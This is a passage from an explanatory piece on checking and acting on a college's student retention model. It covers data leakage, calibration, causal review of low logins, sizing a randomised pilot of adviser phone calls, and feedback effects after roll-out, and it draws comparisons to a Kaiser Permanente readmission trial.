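The analyst first checks the dates for leakage. Every feature must be available by the day of the decision, and the data must cover only students still enrolled on that day. The college wants to act at the end of week four, but the login column covers the whole first term, so a student who left in October has few logins. The analyst rebuilds the column from the first four weeks and retrains the model. The AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.76, and logins still rank first. About 300 students a year now count as having few logins, and 80 percent of them return the next autumn, compared with 92 percent of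 the rest.

The next check is accuracy on a later cohort. The analyst trains the model on students who entered up to 2024 and tests it on those who entered in 2025, which gives an AUC of 0.74. A small drop from earlier estimates is normal. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.80 in use, while early work on the system had estimated 0.86. The model should also clearly beat a simple rule, such as sorting students by their first assignment mark. If it doesn't, the college gains little from the model, and the model's feature ranking deserves little attention.

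Calibration means that predicted risks match actual rates, and it has to hold within groups of students as well as overall. The model gives the college's 150 part-time students an average risk of 20 percent, which implies 30 departures. If the risks were right, the number would usually fall between 20 and 40. Only 15 leave, so the model is poorly calibrated for this group, probably because many part-time students download a week's material in one sitting. The analyst adds a column for part-time study, retrains the model and repeats the check on another cohort.

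The analyst then computes rank intervals by retraining the model on bootstrap samples. Logins, page views and submitted assignments all have intervals of 1 to 3. These intervals are precise enough if the college would intervene in the same way whichever of the three ranked first. It can then treat them as one group, activity on the course site.

The model that predicts best may not have the most stable ranking. *Governance Readiness Beyond Predictive Performance* (Imtiaz, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost with a multilevel logistic regression, which allows for differences between institutions, on 16,847 US students. XGBoost had the higher AUC, 0.814 against 0.772. But its feature rankings agreed less across bootstrap samples, with a rank correlation of 0.713 against 0.893, and its errors differed more between racial and income groups. Imtiaz and colleagues combine these measures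 into one readiness score. The regression scores higher under four of five sets of weights, though the choice of weights is a matter of judgement. A college that plans to act on the ranking has more reason to choose the regression. One that only wants a list of students to call might reasonably choose XGBoost if it can correct the group differences.

### Would acting on it help?

Liu, Barocas and colleagues point out in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* that most fields offer many possible interventions for each person, so it is hard to choose one from a predicted outcome. It is also hard to choose one from a low login count, so the college needs a causal review, in which advisers and students help work out why the pattern exists.

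Advisers know what help students already get and which students get it, and students know things that aren't in the data. The college interviews 40 students with few logins. It includes some from earlier years who stayed, because a reason that is equally common among those who stayed and those who left is a poor explanation for leaving.

| Main reason for few logins | Students |
|---|---|
| Paid work takes up the time | 14 |
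| No reliable computer | 9 |
| Lost interest or planning to transfer | 8 |
| Downloads everything at once | 6 |
| Forgot, or did not know what was on the site | 3 |

Reminders help only the students in the last row. The students who lost interest are the least likely to agree to an interview, so the true share of students who need a reminder is probably even smaller. The review replaces the dean's proposal with a phone call from an adviser, who asks what is wrong and can arrange a laptop loan, a change of timetable or an emergency grant.

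A proposal passes the review if its supporters can name the action, explain step by step how it should keep students enrolled, and list what else could produce the pattern. They should draw this as a causal graph, including unrecorded influences. As Zapata Gonzalez notes, nobody can confirm that such a graph is exactly right, but drawing it lets others challenge its assumptions. For example, an adviser might object that students who answer the phone would have stayed anyway.

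That objection matters for the next check, which is to estimate the effect. Over four years, some advisers had already, on their own initiative, phoned students with few logins, reaching 500 of 1,200. After adjustment for recorded differences, retention is four percentage points higher among the students they reached, with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 9. Motivation alone could produce this difference if motivated students were 20 points more likely to stay and 20 points more common among those who answered than among those who weren't reached.

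An estimate passes only if it excludes effects too small to be worth the cost and only an implausibly strong hidden confounder could explain it away. This estimate fails both tests. The calls may still work, but the college can't yet treat them as proven, and the sensible next step is a randomised pilot.

### How large does the pilot have to be?

Suppose the college hopes that calls will raise retention among students with few logins from 80 to 83 percent. It wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if calls do nothing. The number of students needed in each arm of the trial is

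$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two retention rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With the college's numbers,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1411)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}620$$

The trial therefore needs about 5,240 students. With 300 eligible students a year, enrolling them would take more than 17 years. The required sample size depends heavily on the size of the effect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

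| Change the trial should detect | Students per arm |
|---|---|
| Retention from 80% to 81.5% | 10,800 |
| Retention from 80% to 83% | 2,620 |
| Retention from 80% to 85% | 900 |
| Retention from 80% to 90% | 200 |
| Renewing financial aid on time, from 29% to 40% | 290 |

The top row shows the case where calls would raise retention by three points among the students reached, but advisers reach only half of them. The average effect halves, and the trial needs about four times as many students. Comparing only the students whom advisers reached would bring back the problem that students who answer the phone may differ from those who don't.

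The college should also record whether staff carry out the trial as planned. Liu and colleagues mention a large Swiss pilot that randomised whether employment caseworkers could see which programme a model recommended for each job-seeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Such a trial can show that giving caseworkers recommendations changes little, but not whether the recommended programmes would have worked.

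Before the pilot starts, the college should write down the main outcome, the number of students and the smallest gain that would justify continuing. The pilot passes if the whole confidence interval lies above that gain. If the interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the calls failed.

### What a small college can do

Eighteen colleges like this one could run the trial together in a single year. Each would randomise its own students, so differences between colleges would not distort the comparison, and all would need to use the same script and definition of retention. Pooling can also help with the model. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that small school districts often have too little data to train an accurate model and have to borrow from others. A borrowed model needs the same checks on local students,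 since a login may mean something different on another college's site.

A college that can't find partners can measure an outcome that happens sooner than retention and changes more. Athey and colleagues cite an experiment at Arizona State University in which redesigned reminder emails raised on-time renewal of financial aid from 29 to 40 percent. Detecting a change that large takes only about 290 students per arm. For the phone calls, a natural choice is whether students hand in their next assignment. If half normally do, a one-year pilot with 150 students per arm could detect a rise to about 66 percent, and a two-year pilot could detect a rise to about 61 percent. Such an outcome is useful only if improving it helps students stay enrolled.

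A college that doesn't want to deny anyone help can run a trial with a waiting list. If advisers can call 150 students in week five and the other 150 in week ten, the college can choose the first group by lottery. The second group is then the comparison group until week ten. This design doesn't reduce the number of students a trial needs, and it can't measure the calls' effect on next year's retention, because by then everyone has had a call.

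The retention model can make any of these trials more precise, whether or not the features it uses cause students to stay. If the risk score and other facts recorded before the calls explain 20 percent of the variation in who stays, adjusting for them cuts the number of students needed by about 20 percent, from 2,620 to about 2,100 per arm.

A small college can also adopt a programme that has done well in a large trial elsewhere, such as CUNY's ASAP. It would then mainly need to check that its students and staffing are similar to those in the trial and that it delivers the programme in full.

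### After the roll-out

An intervention that works changes the records used to train the next model. Before the calls, 20 percent of students with few logins leave, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Suppose the calls work far better than the college hoped and halve the first figure to 10 percent. The gap in the new records is then only two percentage points. If logins were independent of the other features, their mean absolute SHAP value would fall from 0.045 to 0.0075 in a model trained on those records. An administrator might conclude that logins no longer matter and cancel the calls, and the departure rate among students with few logins would return to 20 percent.

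In Wisconsin, this effect would have taken years to appear. The model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first scores date from 2013–14, so some pupils in three of those five cohorts may have received help because of their scores.

Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such mixed records can go wrong when the help changes or when another institution adopts the model. Risk estimates can also be too high if they are based on records from before a reform, a problem that Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions". To predict instead what would happen without the programme, the college has to record who was offered a call, who received one and when, and it needs some comparable students who did not get one. If it calls all students with few logins, after a few years it will have no recent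 evidence about what happens to them without calls.

The college could keep randomising on a small scale, for example by giving a random tenth of eligible students only the usual support. That is 30 students a year, too few to judge the programme annually, but the evidence will accumulate over time. If the college finds this unacceptable, it can instead randomise the week of the call and at least learn whether earlier calls work better.

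The programme passes its yearly review if students still receive the calls, the gap between them and the comparison group has not disappeared, and no group of students is doing worse. The model's accuracy is a poor measure of success because it can fall when the help works. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk label should be a "self-negating prophecy". If every flagged student stayed because of the help, every flag would look like a false alarm.

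### A hospital system that tested its estimate

Hospitals have the same problem with patients who return soon after going home. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme for high-risk patients at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California. A case manager visits the patient before discharge, phones within 48 hours, arranges a doctor's appointment and keeps calling for 30 days. Patients qualify if a model estimates their risk of readmission or death at 25 percent or more. The model learned from records that predate the programme, so it initially avoided the feedback problem.

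An early analysis estimated that the programme prevented about 1,200 readmissions and 300 deaths a year, but found that it worked somewhat less well for the patients at highest risk. Marafino and colleagues then applied a causal forest to about 1.5 million hospital stays. They estimated that choosing patients by expected benefit instead of risk could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions.

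This estimate was weaker for lower-risk patients because it relied on extrapolation. The programme had gone to patients above the 25 percent line, so the records included few if any lower-risk patients who had received it.

Kaiser Permanente tested the idea before relying on it. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and Kipnis, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 9,959 low-risk patients at 19 hospitals to the programme or usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7 percent of patients in the programme returned to hospital, compared with 8.2 percent of those in usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the two arms were about the same size, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 1.6 percentage points to an increase of 0.6, so the expansion might be useful or might do nothing.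 A trial would need about 46,000 patients per arm to detect a half-point difference reliably.

The trial took only eight months because readmission appears within 30 days, but it was inconclusive even with nearly 10,000 patients. A college that estimates effects from its own records has far fewer students and waits longer for the outcome, so it has even less reason to skip the pilot or to expect a clear answer from a small one. Marafino, quoted by Kaiser Permanente on an earlier study, said health systems rarely test whether predictive tools improve the outcomes they care about.

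### Does waiting for proof cost students?

If the calls do raise retention by three points, the college loses nine more of its 300 students with few logins each year that it doesn't make them. Those students can't serve as a control group in a later trial. Insisting on a conclusive experiment before offering any help would do real harm, and most of what colleges already do for students has never been tested that way.

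A trial doesn't have to delay help. If advisers have time to call only 150 students, another 150 will go without a call however the college chooses. Choosing at random then doesn't reduce the overall benefit, unless the college already knows who would benefit most.

The amount of proof required should also depend on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a call costs $20 and a student who stays brings in $8,000 in tuition the following year. The calls break even if they raise retention by a quarter of a percentage point. Detecting an effect that small would take about 400,000 students per arm, so no college could prove that its calls break even. A college can reasonably start calling based on the causal review and watch for harm. Tutoring at $400 a student has to raise retention by five percentage points to break even, and a trial with 900 students per arm is enough to detect that. Counting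 what a degree is worth to the student would lower the break-even point for both.

Even inexpensive help can do harm. Some companies lost customers by sending them retention offers, and a student who receives a warning may conclude that they are expected to fail. Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee, told The Markup that listing children as high-risk means "you're not even giving them a chance". An adviser can avoid much of this harm by asking how the term is going without mentioning the score.

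The case for acting early is much weaker when the action takes something away, such as a place on a demanding course or the funding for a service. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that making decisions about individuals by optimising predictive accuracy should be presumed illegitimate. That presumption seems too strong for a phone call the student can ignore, but it is a fair starting point for moving a student to an easier programme against her wishes.

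The invented college drops the login reminders and starts the calls this term, using a lottery to decide which students are called in week five and which wait until week ten. It immediately lends laptops to students who say they need one. The dean had also wanted to cut tutoring, which came last in the ranking, but the college keeps it until someone has estimated its effect.
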